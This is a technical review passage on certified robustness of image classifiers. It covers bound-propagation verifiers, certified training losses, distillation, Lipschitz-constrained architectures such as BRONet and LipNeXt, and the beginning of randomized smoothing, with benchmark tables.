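CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, replaces intervals with straight lines. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u and both have the same sign, the ReLU is already linear there. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is called unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

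The verifier works backwards from the logit difference. It substitutes the lower line where a neuron has a positive weight and the upper line where the weight is negative. When it reaches the input, it has a linear bound, z_i ≥ a·x′ + c for every x′ in the ball. The minimum of the right-hand side over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x is a·x + c − ε Σ|a_j|.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with l = −1 and u = 1, the lower bound is αx − (x + 1)/2. With α = 1/2 it equals −1/2 for every x, but with α = 0 or α = 1 its minimum is −1, the same as IBP's bound. A refinement, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts slopes such as α by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the certificate remains sound.

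If a gap remains, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case. The verifier bounds both cases, discards any whose bound is positive, and splits the others again. Once no unstable ReLU remains, the answer is exact, so the method is complete given enough time.

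Each split adds a condition that the bounds must use. In the example, when the first neuron's input is at least zero, that neuron equals x, and the lower bound becomes x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2. A verifier that ignores the condition x ≥ 0 and minimises over −1 to 1 gets −1, which is worse than before the split. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) subtracts βx from the expression, with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Where x ≥ 0, this can only lower the expression, so the bound remains valid there. With β = 1/2, the bound is −1/2. After a split on the second neuron as well, the best multipliers give 0, the true value.

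Linear-programming solvers can solve the same problem, but they run poorly on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues' method runs well on graphics processors and was up to a thousand times faster than the solvers on a standard CIFAR-10 test suite. The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, won the international competition for neural network verifiers in 2021.

### NP-completeness and timeouts

A network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations of on and off states. Once these states are fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly check whether an error is possible. The hard part is finding a combination that allows an error. ReLUs can imitate logic gates, so asking whether some input causes an error can encode the question of whether a logical formula can be made true, a classic NP-complete problem. Later papers credit *Reluplex* (2017), which presents an early solver for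 ReLU networks, with the proof that exact verification is NP-complete.

The severity of this problem depends on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues used IBP to count unstable ReLUs in CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255. On average, 65.5% of ReLUs were unstable after adversarial training, compared with 1.18% after IBP training. This is why verifiers rarely finish on adversarially trained networks, even when those networks resist attacks well.

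Papers set a time limit for verification and count an undecided image as not certified. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a linear relaxation if the solver failed, and counted the image as attackable if the relaxation also failed. Recent limits range from 10 to 30 minutes. A timeout can only lower certified accuracy, so the result is still a valid lower bound on robust accuracy if the verifier has no bugs. But it also depends on the verifier, its settings and the hardware.

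Two measurements on TinyImageNet show how much this can matter. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 17.4% on the first 500 images for an adversarially trained network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports roughly zero for a similar network with nearly the same accuracy under attack, using the same ten-image test as Mao and colleagues. If the true rate were 17.4%, ten random images would all fail about 15% of the time, so the second result hardly contradicts the first.

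### Losses for certified training

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds inside the loss. Ideally training would minimise the largest cross-entropy anywhere in the ball, but computing that is as hard as exact verification. An attacked image x_adv gives a value that is too low, and a sound verifier gives one that is too high:

L_adv = L(f(x_adv), y) ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_ver = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−z̲_i)).

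L_ver is cross-entropy with each logit difference replaced by its lower bound. It is small only when IBP can prove that the network has a large margin over the whole ball.

**The IBP loss** combines this with the loss on the clean image:

L_IBP = κ·L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ)·L_ver.

Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and lower it to 1/2 while the training radius grows from zero to its target. Training is unstable without this gradual start. They found that a network can adapt to IBP during training, making the loose bounds fairly tight.

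**CROWN-IBP**, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), takes IBP bounds for the inner layers and a CROWN bound for the output. It replaces z̲ in L_ver with a mixture:

z̲_mix = (1 − v)·z̲_IBP + v·z̲_CROWN-IBP.

The weight v can fall from 1 to 0 during training, so the tighter bound stabilises the early phase and the IBP bound replaces it later. Methods that train on tighter relaxations have usually done worse than IBP. Müller and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter bounds make the loss harder to optimise.

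Pure IBP training greatly reduces clean accuracy, because it must reduce the looseness of the bounds as well as real weaknesses in the network. A note to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* gives an early sign of the remedy. It reports that Gowal and colleagues needed an extra adversarial-training loss to reach 68.44% verified error on CIFAR-10, and that the error without it, also verified with IBP, was 73.52%.

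**SABR**, Müller and colleagues' method, applies IBP to a smaller box around an attacked point. It chooses a fraction λ, sets τ = λε, and runs an attack to find x_adv. It then moves x_adv just far enough towards x for a box of radius τ to fit inside the original ball. With x′ for the new centre,

L_SABR = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−z̲_i(x′, τ))),

where z̲_i(x′, τ) is the IBP bound over the small box. Suppose a pixel entry has brightness 100, ε is eight steps and λ is 1/4. If the attack moves the entry to 108, SABR centres the box at 106, and the box runs from 104 to 108. As λ approaches 0 the method becomes adversarial training, and at λ = 1 it is IBP training. The loss ignores the rest of the ball, so it is not a sound bound on the worst case. That doesn't affect the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the full ball after training.

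**MTL-IBP** is simpler still. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, add the two losses with a weight w between 0 and 1:

L_MTL-IBP = (1 − w)·L_adv + w·L_ver.

Their variant CC-IBP mixes the logit differences instead, applying a single cross-entropy to (1 − w)·z_i(x_adv) + w·z̲_i. The best weight depends heavily on the radius. De Palma's MTL-IBP runs on CIFAR-10 use w = 0.004 at 2/255 and w = 0.5 at 8/255.

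De Palma and colleagues argue that a loss's ability to vary continuously from L_adv to L_ver matters much more than its exact form. Consistent with this, SABR and their own losses performed similarly after careful tuning. They also tested the common assumption that a training loss should approximate the true worst-case loss as closely as possible. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the best trade-off came from losses that overestimated the worst-case loss at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255. They could compute the near-exact loss for only 100 images, but the result is evidence against choosing a loss by how closely it approximates the worst case.

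These methods rely on strong verifiers. When Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the accuracy certified by IBP fell quickly, while the accuracy certified by a branch-and-bound verifier first rose and then fell.

### The CNN7 protocol

Most of this work uses the CNN7 architecture, which has seven convolutional and linear layers. A ReLU and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, follow every layer but the last. The standard tests are CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radii 2/255 and 8/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255. Training lasts 160 to 260 epochs in total, starting with one epoch at radius zero and then raising the radius over roughly 80 to 120 epochs. A special initialisation keeps the IBP bounds small early in training.

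Certification runs on all 10,000 evaluation images. Melis and colleagues discard misclassified images, run AutoAttack on the rest, and then try IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and α,β-CROWN in turn, so that the slow method runs only on the hard cases. Even so, certifying their CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 took about 73 hours, compared with about seven hours for training. Certification at 8/255 took ten hours.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy for three losses, all from Mao and colleagues' library CTBENCH, as Melis and colleagues list them.

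| Training loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean / certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean / certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

At the small radii, MTL-IBP, which adds attacks to the loss, improved on IBP by about eight points or more in both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by almost six points, but certified accuracy rose by only 0.13 points, or 13 images. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a basic limitation at this radius. SortNet, a different design that generalises the earlier ℓ∞-distance nets, has led there. Each entry is a single point on a trade-off curve, so Kaulen and colleagues compare whole Pareto fronts.

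### Distillation from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks have much better clean accuracy than certified ones. Two papers from 2026 try to transfer some of this accuracy to certified networks by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both, the teacher is a fixed, adversarially trained CNN7, and the student is a CNN7 trained with a certified-training loss.

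De Palma's method, CC-Dist, matches features, the d activations just before the last layer. Let t_j be the teacher's feature j on the clean image. For the student, the method builds an interval from h̲_j to h̄_j by mixing the feature's value on the attacked image with its IBP bounds, using the same weight w as CC-IBP. The loss penalises the end of the interval that is farther from the teacher:

L_CC-Dist = L_CC-IBP + (5/d)·Σ_j max{ (h̲_j − t_j)², (h̄_j − t_j)² }.

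AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, matches probabilities instead. It takes MTL-IBP and replaces the adversarial loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when two probability distributions agree:

L_AD-CERT = (1 − w)·KL( P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv) ) + w·L_ver.

This gives training a finite target margin, whereas cross-entropy with a fixed label always falls further as the margin grows. The divergence is smallest when the student's logit difference between classes i and j equals log(p_i/p_j), where p_i and p_j are the teacher's probabilities for those classes. If the teacher gives the true class 0.90 and a rival 0.05, the target is log 18, or about 2.9. Above that target, a larger margin still lowers the certified term but no longer lowers the adversarial term.

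The table shows clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are De Palma's means over six runs, and the AD-CERT figures are Melis and colleagues' main results.

| Benchmark | CC-IBP, no teacher | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 69.03 / 63.51% | 81.59 / 70.62 / 64.43% | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 36.06 / 34.89% | 55.18 / 36.40 / 35.05% | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84% |
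| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 30.00 / 26.45% | 43.86 / 32.30 / 27.61% | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19% |

The evidence for CC-Dist is cleaner, because De Palma trained the baseline with the same code and switched off only the distillation term. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, all three accuracies rose, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two methods did not overlap. On ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels, clean accuracy rose from 26.41% to 28.62% and certified accuracy from 13.56% to 14.12%. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy was clear. De Palma tuned settings on the evaluation images, as earlier papers had done, so the absolute figures are probably somewhat too high.

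AD-CERT has consistently but only slightly higher certified accuracy than MTL-IBP, its natural baseline. Compared with the MTL-IBP figures in the earlier table, it gained 0.67 points at 2/255, 0.43 at 8/255 and 0.46 on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy rose by about four points on TinyImageNet but fell by 0.59 at 8/255. Over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy averaged 35.78%, against 35.05% for MTL-IBP, whose results varied by 0.90 points between runs.

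Melis and colleagues report a much larger lead for AD-CERT over CC-Dist, with 65.20% against 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255. They trained both methods in the same library, with the same teacher and AD-CERT's settings, and they accept that more tuning of CC-Dist could narrow the gap. De Palma's CC-Dist network had reached 64.60%. Most of the 5.4-point gap therefore seems to come from the set-up, since the two methods are about half a point apart when each runs in its original code.

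A higher certified accuracy also does not establish that a network is more robust. At 2/255, AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy (65.08%, against 64.43% for CC-Dist), but CC-Dist has the higher accuracy under attack (70.62%, against 68.39% for AD-CERT). Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, and the ranges overlap.

It is also unclear how much the teacher's robustness contributes. In single runs at 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.85% with a robust teacher and 35.37% with an ordinary one, while CC-IBP without a teacher certified 34.80%. About half the gain appeared with an ordinary teacher, though differences this small could be noise. The choice of images on which the student matches the teacher matters far more when the training loss has no certified term. At 2/255, a student that matched the robust teacher only on clean images had 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack,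 compared with 73.62% for one that matched it on attacked images.

Distillation recovers only part of the accuracy lost in certified training. At 8/255, De Palma's teacher had 78.16% clean accuracy and its student had 55.13%. The gap was much smaller under AutoAttack, at 41.62% for the teacher and 36.80% for the student. But of the first 500 test images, the verifier certified none for the teacher and 35.8% for the student.

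## Certified accuracy from Lipschitz bounds

Certifying a single network by branch and bound can take days, but a known Lipschitz constant makes the search unnecessary. One forward pass gives the margin, and dividing it by a fixed number gives a certified radius. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) ran this certification on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute. The hard part is building and training a network that has a small, known Lipschitz constant but still has large margins.

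### The certificate and its proof

Let F(x) be the vector of logits for an image x. The network is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if, for every x and every change δ,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L·‖δ‖₂.

Write d for the change in the logits, F(x + δ) − F(x). The difference between the true class y and a rival i then changes by d_y − d_i. This number is the dot product of d with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality d_y − d_i is at most √2·‖d‖₂ in size, and therefore at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. If M is the margin at x, every rival satisfies

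F_y(x + δ) − F_i(x + δ) ≥ M − √2·L·‖δ‖₂.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ is less than M/(√2·L), so the prediction cannot change within that distance. This is the certified radius.

If L is the Lipschitz constant with both images and logits measured in ℓ∞, a perturbation δ changes each logit by at most L·‖δ‖∞. In the worst case, the true class's logit falls by that amount and another logit rises by the same amount, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 2L. For a general ℓp norm, Brau and colleagues give the divisor as 2^(1/q)·L, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

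If a network has L = 1 in ℓ2 and an image has a margin of 0.5, the image's certified radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354. The image therefore counts towards certified accuracy at a radius of 72/255 (0.282) but not at 108/255 (0.424), which would need a margin of 0.60. In general, certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images whose margin is greater than √2·L·ε, so a single pass over the test set gives it for every radius.

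Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both M and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Inflating the scores therefore doesn't improve the certificate, though it can improve cross-entropy. Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with two networks and one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on the image, but a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. Since a margin can fall by at most √2·L per unit of distance, this network's L must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image with a margin of only 0.34.

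The √2 bound can be tightened when the last layer is linear. The difference between logits j and i then changes by at most ‖w_j − w_i‖·K per unit of input distance, where w_j and w_i are the last layer's weight rows for the two classes and K is the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer. GloRo, a 2021 training method that Hu and colleagues build on, uses this constant for each pair of classes. This constant is never larger than √2 times the norm of the last layer times K, and it is smaller when the two rows point in similar directions.

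### Multiplying the layer norms

Nobody can compute L exactly for a network of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard. An upper bound is easy, though. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g·‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g·L_f·‖x − x′‖,

so the constants of successive layers multiply. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, collect the proofs for common components. A linear or convolutional layer has a constant equal to its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. A ReLU has constant 1. The product of the spectral norms therefore bounds the whole network.

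The bound is sound but often very loose, because it multiplies the layer norms as if every layer stretched the same direction as far as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Both have norm 2, so the product is 4, yet together they return every input unchanged and the true constant is 1. The error compounds with depth, since twenty layers of norm 2 give a bound of about a million whatever the true constant is. The bound also has to hold for every pair of inputs, including very different images, while a certificate covers only a small ball around one input.

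Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* on two CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, which had 85.3% and 87.5% clean accuracy. Under a 100-step PGD attack at ℓ2 radius 36/255, the networks still classified 41.2% and 32.5% of the test images correctly, but certified accuracy was 0.0% for both. Some of that gap may be real weakness that PGD missed, but a certified accuracy of zero makes the certificate useless for these networks.

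Some layers, such as the dot-product attention central to transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Dot-product attention multiplies the input by itself, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Hu and colleagues (2023) tried replacements for attention with a Lipschitz bound, but none was competitive with their convolutional network.

### Penalising norms with power iteration

One remedy is to keep the architecture and make large norms costly during training. This requires an estimate of each layer's spectral norm, and power iteration supplies it. For a weight matrix W, start from a random vector u and repeat two steps:

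v = Wu/‖Wu‖, then u = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖.

Each round multiplies the part of u along a singular direction by the square of that direction's stretch factor, so the direction with the largest factor soon dominates. The estimate of the norm is ‖Wu‖. For a matrix that stretches one coordinate by 3 and the other by 1, with u starting halfway between the two axes, the estimate is 2.236 at first, 2.984 after one round and 2.9998 after two. It approaches the true norm, 3, from below. Stopping early therefore gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large, which can make the certificate unsound.

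Convergence is slow when the largest factors are close together. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Huang and colleagues needed 137 iterations on average. Training can't afford that at every step, so researchers typically run between one and ten iterations and start from the vector that the previous step reached. Huang and colleagues measured how much the shortcut matters:

| Start of each power iteration | Iterations per step | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
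|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7% | 0.5% |
| Random | 5 | 73.7% | 46.0% |
| Random | 10 | 72.0% | 51.6% |
| Saved vector | 2 | 70.7% | 54.3% |

With two iterations from a random start, the norm estimates in the training loss were far too low, so the loss did little to limit the true norms. The resulting network had the highest clean accuracy of the four but almost no certified predictions.

These experiments used a local bound, which tightens the product for each image. Interval bounds identify the ReLUs that stay at zero over the whole ball. Those neurons can't pass on any change, so their rows and columns drop out of the weight matrices, and removing rows or columns never raises a spectral norm. Huang and colleagues also capped each ReLU at a learned upper limit so that more neurons would be constant. Applying the local bound to an already trained network raised certified accuracy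 only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the bound gave 54.3%, so a better estimate of L helps mainly when the network can adapt to it.

The local bound requires a separate power iteration for each image, but most images don't need it. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the global bound certified 51.0% of images, and the network misclassified another 35.2%, either outright or under PGD attack. Only the remaining 13.8% needed the local bound.

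Residual connections can make Lipschitz bounds loose. A residual block computes x + g(x), and its usual bound is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g. If g(x) = −x/2, the bound is 1.5, although the block halves its input and so has a constant of 0.5. Hu and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in their LiResNet architecture by making the residual branch a single convolution. The sum x + Conv(x) is then also a single convolution, with 1 added to the central kernel entries that connect each channel to itself, and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. The non-linear activation comes after the sum.

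This allowed deeper networks. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, LiResNet's certified accuracy rose from 65.5% with six blocks to 66.6% with eighteen. A conventional residual network stayed near 60% at every depth. A plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% with six blocks to 59.2% with twelve, and failed to train with eighteen. LiResNet also gave the first deterministic certificates on full ImageNet, with 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy at 36/255.

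### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

The alternative is to rule out large norms by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, which makes the product 1 at any depth. Orthogonal matrices (WᵀW = I) are the natural choice because they preserve the length of every vector. They also remove the looseness in the earlier example, since no direction stretches in one layer and shrinks in the next.

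Gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal, so most methods train free parameters and compute an orthogonal matrix from them. A recent example is the block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Take any matrix V with m rows and n independent columns, where n is less than m, and set

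P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ and W = I − 2P.

P is symmetric. It also satisfies P² = P, because the VᵀV in the middle of the product cancels one of the two inverses. Therefore

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I,

and ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖² for every x. Whatever values training gives to V, the layer has Lipschitz constant exactly 1.

With V = (1, 2)ᵀ, for instance, VᵀV = 5 and

W = [0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The vector (3, 1) becomes (1, −3), and both have length √10. V itself becomes (−1, −2). Geometrically, W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V were square with independent columns, everything would be reversed and W would be −I for all V, which is why n must be smaller than m. A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric and a quarter turn is not.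 Two reflections in succession do make a rotation, however.

Lai and colleagues use a Fourier transform to make convolutions orthogonal, because orthogonalising the slices of a kernel separately does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Taken over the pixel positions, the transform turns a circular convolution, whose kernel wraps around the image edges, into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. They apply the formula for W to each of these matrices, using the complex conjugate transpose in place of the ordinary one, and then transform back. The Fourier transform scales all lengths by the same constant, which the inverse transform cancels, so the convolution preserves length too.

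Brau and colleagues list the formulas for the main alternatives. In the table, θ stands for the free parameters, A for θ − θᵀ, and σ for the ReLU. D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

| Layer | Formula | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | W = exp(A) | Orthogonal, but a truncated series replaces the exponential |
| Cayley | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal; requires a matrix inverse |
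| AOL | W = θD^(−1/2) | Norm at most 1, and nearly orthogonal after training |
| CPL | x − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀσ(θx + b) | Residual layer with its ReLU built in; 1-Lipschitz as a whole |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b) | Like CPL, with AOL's scaling |
| BRO | W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Orthogonal, with no series or iteration |

*Orthogonium*, a software library that a 2025 workshop paper of the same name describes, offers many such layers behind one interface.

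Lai and colleagues tested SOC, BRO and a third orthogonal layer, LOT, in the same lightweight network with the same loss. The choice of layer made only a modest difference. On CIFAR-100, at a radius of 36/255, the widest versions reached a certified accuracy of 35.5% with SOC, 36.1% with LOT and 36.7% with BRO. On TinyImageNet, BRO reached 28.4% and SOC 27.3%, while LOT ran out of memory.

The activation function seems to matter more. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz but discards every negative value, so differences between images shrink as they pass through it. MaxMin sorts values in pairs, larger first, which preserves the vector's length. In Huang and colleagues' tables, GloRo networks of the same design certified 49.3% of CIFAR-10 images with ReLU and 58.4% with MaxMin, and clean accuracy rose from 70.7% to 77.0%.

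### LipNeXt

These constructions take a lot of computation and memory because the network must evaluate the formula, and differentiate through it, in every layer at every training step. Hu and colleagues (2023) found that Cayley and SOC networks did not easily fit into memory with 224×224 images. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues (2026) presented at the ICLR conference, removes both the formula and the convolution.

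Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimiser keeps them so. An ordinary update adds a small matrix to the weights. LipNeXt multiplies instead:

X_new = X·exp(A),

where the optimiser builds A from the gradient and makes it skew-symmetric, meaning Aᵀ = −A. The transpose of exp(A) is then exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal, and so is its product with X. Computing a matrix exponential is slow, but with a small learning rate A is small and I + A + A²/2 is nearly exact. The optimiser adds a third or fourth power of A when its norm is larger, and uses the full exponential from norm 1 upwards.

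The small errors accumulate. If A rotates a plane by 0.03 radians, the truncated series lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million, which adds up to 0.1% after 10,000 such steps. LipNeXt therefore replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting channels. One sixteenth of the channels move one pixel to the left, and equal shares move right, up and down, with wrap-around at the edges. The other three quarters stay in place. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues justify shifting with a theorem that a circular convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible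 change of sign. The theorem is too broad as stated, because the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 also preserves length on a row of four pixels. It holds when the kernel is small relative to the image, as in nearly all practical networks.

A full block adds a learned value to each pixel position and mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R. It then shifts the result, undoes the mixing with Rᵀ, and applies another orthogonal matrix M. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. After the last block, pooling replaces each channel with its Euclidean length over all positions. No step has a Lipschitz constant above 1.

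Removing the shift lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because information could no longer pass between pixels before the pooling. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

### Results without generated data

The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, all in per cent. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network of BRO layers. None of these networks was trained on artificial images, which raise both kinds of accuracy on CIFAR. All the numbers come from Hu and colleagues (2026), who took most of the older ones from earlier papers.

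| Network (parameters on CIFAR) | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (136 million) | 71.6 / 64.0 / 56.4 / **49.0** | – | 43.7 / 33.7 / 26.3 / 20.7 |
| SLL (236 million) | 73.3 / 64.8 / 55.7 / 47.1 | 32.1 / 23.2 / 16.8 / 12.0 | 47.8 / 36.7 / 28.3 / **22.2** |
| LiResNet (83 million) | 81.0 / 69.8 / 56.3 / 42.9 | 40.9 / 26.2 / 15.7 / 8.9 | 53.0 / 40.2 / 28.3 / 19.2 |
| BRONet (68 million) | 81.6 / 70.6 / 57.2 / 42.5 | 41.2 / 29.0 / 19.0 / 12.1 | 54.3 / 40.2 / 29.1 / 20.3 |
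| LipNeXt (64 million) | 81.5 / 71.2 / **59.2** / 45.9 | 42.5 / 32.0 / 21.8 / 15.2 | 53.3 / 41.3 / 30.5 / 21.8 |
| LipNeXt (256 million) | **85.0** / **73.2** / 58.8 / 43.3 | **45.5** / **35.0** / **25.9** / **18.0** | **57.4** / **44.1** / **31.9** / **22.2** |

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy in almost every setting, but AOL, from 2022, is still the best on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255. Its 49.0% is 3.1 points above the smaller LipNeXt and 5.7 above the larger one. SLL also beats both LipNeXt models there and ties with the larger one on CIFAR-100 at the same radius. AOL trades clean accuracy, which is 10 to 13 points below LipNeXt's on CIFAR-10, for wider margins on the images it classifies correctly.

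The two LipNeXt networks show the same trade-off. On CIFAR-10, the larger network has higher certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, while the smaller one has higher certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. The ranking therefore depends on the radius, and the training loss partly determines the radius at which a network does best.

LipNeXt's advantage is less clear at equal size than in the bottom row. The 64-million-parameter version beats BRONet on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points at 108/255 but by only 0.6 points at 36/255, which is about the sampling error of a single accuracy measurement. On TinyImageNet it leads by about three points at every radius. The two networks also used different losses, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the architecture.

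### ImageNet

On ImageNet Hu and colleagues (2026) trained LipNeXt with one and two billion parameters, and used separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Radius 36/255: clean / certified | Radius 1: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
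| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report gains over earlier work of 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at 36/255. The 8-point gain is the difference between their model's 22.4% and LiResNet's 14.2%. LiResNet is the only competitor with a result at radius 1, as BRONet, the stronger competitor at 36/255, has none there. LiResNet is also about forty times smaller than their model, or about 23 times smaller if it has the 86 million parameters listed for the ImageNet network in the LiResNet paper. It classified only 18.8% of clean images correctly at this setting, so it performed poorly even without perturbations.

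At 36/255, LipNeXt reaches 41.2% certified accuracy, 3.6 points more than BRONet without generated data (37.6%). With generated data, BRONet reaches 40.7%, half a point below that LipNeXt result but above the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt. Half a point is 250 of the 50,000 validation images, less than twice the standard error of the difference if the two networks' results were independent. LipNeXt's lead in clean accuracy is clearer, at 4.7 points over the better BRONet. Nobody has reported ImageNet results for LipNeXt with generated data, so the two designs have not been compared on equal terms.

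The case for LipNeXt on ImageNet depends more on how its certified accuracy improves with model size. Hu and colleagues trained versions of different sizes on 400 of the 1,000 classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised accuracy steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 32 layers raised accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, and going to 128 layers raised it only to 26.8%.

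LipNeXt also trains quickly for its size. On eight H100 processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, whereas LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. As Brau and colleagues point out, this makes LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant of 1 depend on the accuracy of low-precision arithmetic.

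## Certified accuracy from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f, whereas a Lipschitz network needs special layers or penalties to keep its Lipschitz constant small. Smoothing runs f on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and predicts the class that f returns most often. Averaging over the noise limits how fast the vote can change as the image changes, whatever f computes.

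The noise η is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every entry of the image. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + η) = c ).

f is called the base classifier, and every certificate in this section concerns g. The noise is far larger than the changes it guards against. On a 224×224 colour image with σ = 0.5, its typical ℓ2 length is about 194, while certified radii are around 1.

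### The certified radius

Suppose f returns class A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker moves x by δ. The certificate holds even for the worst base classifier consistent with p.

At a point x + z, the density of noisy copies of x + δ, divided by the density of noisy copies of x, is

exp( (δ·z)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

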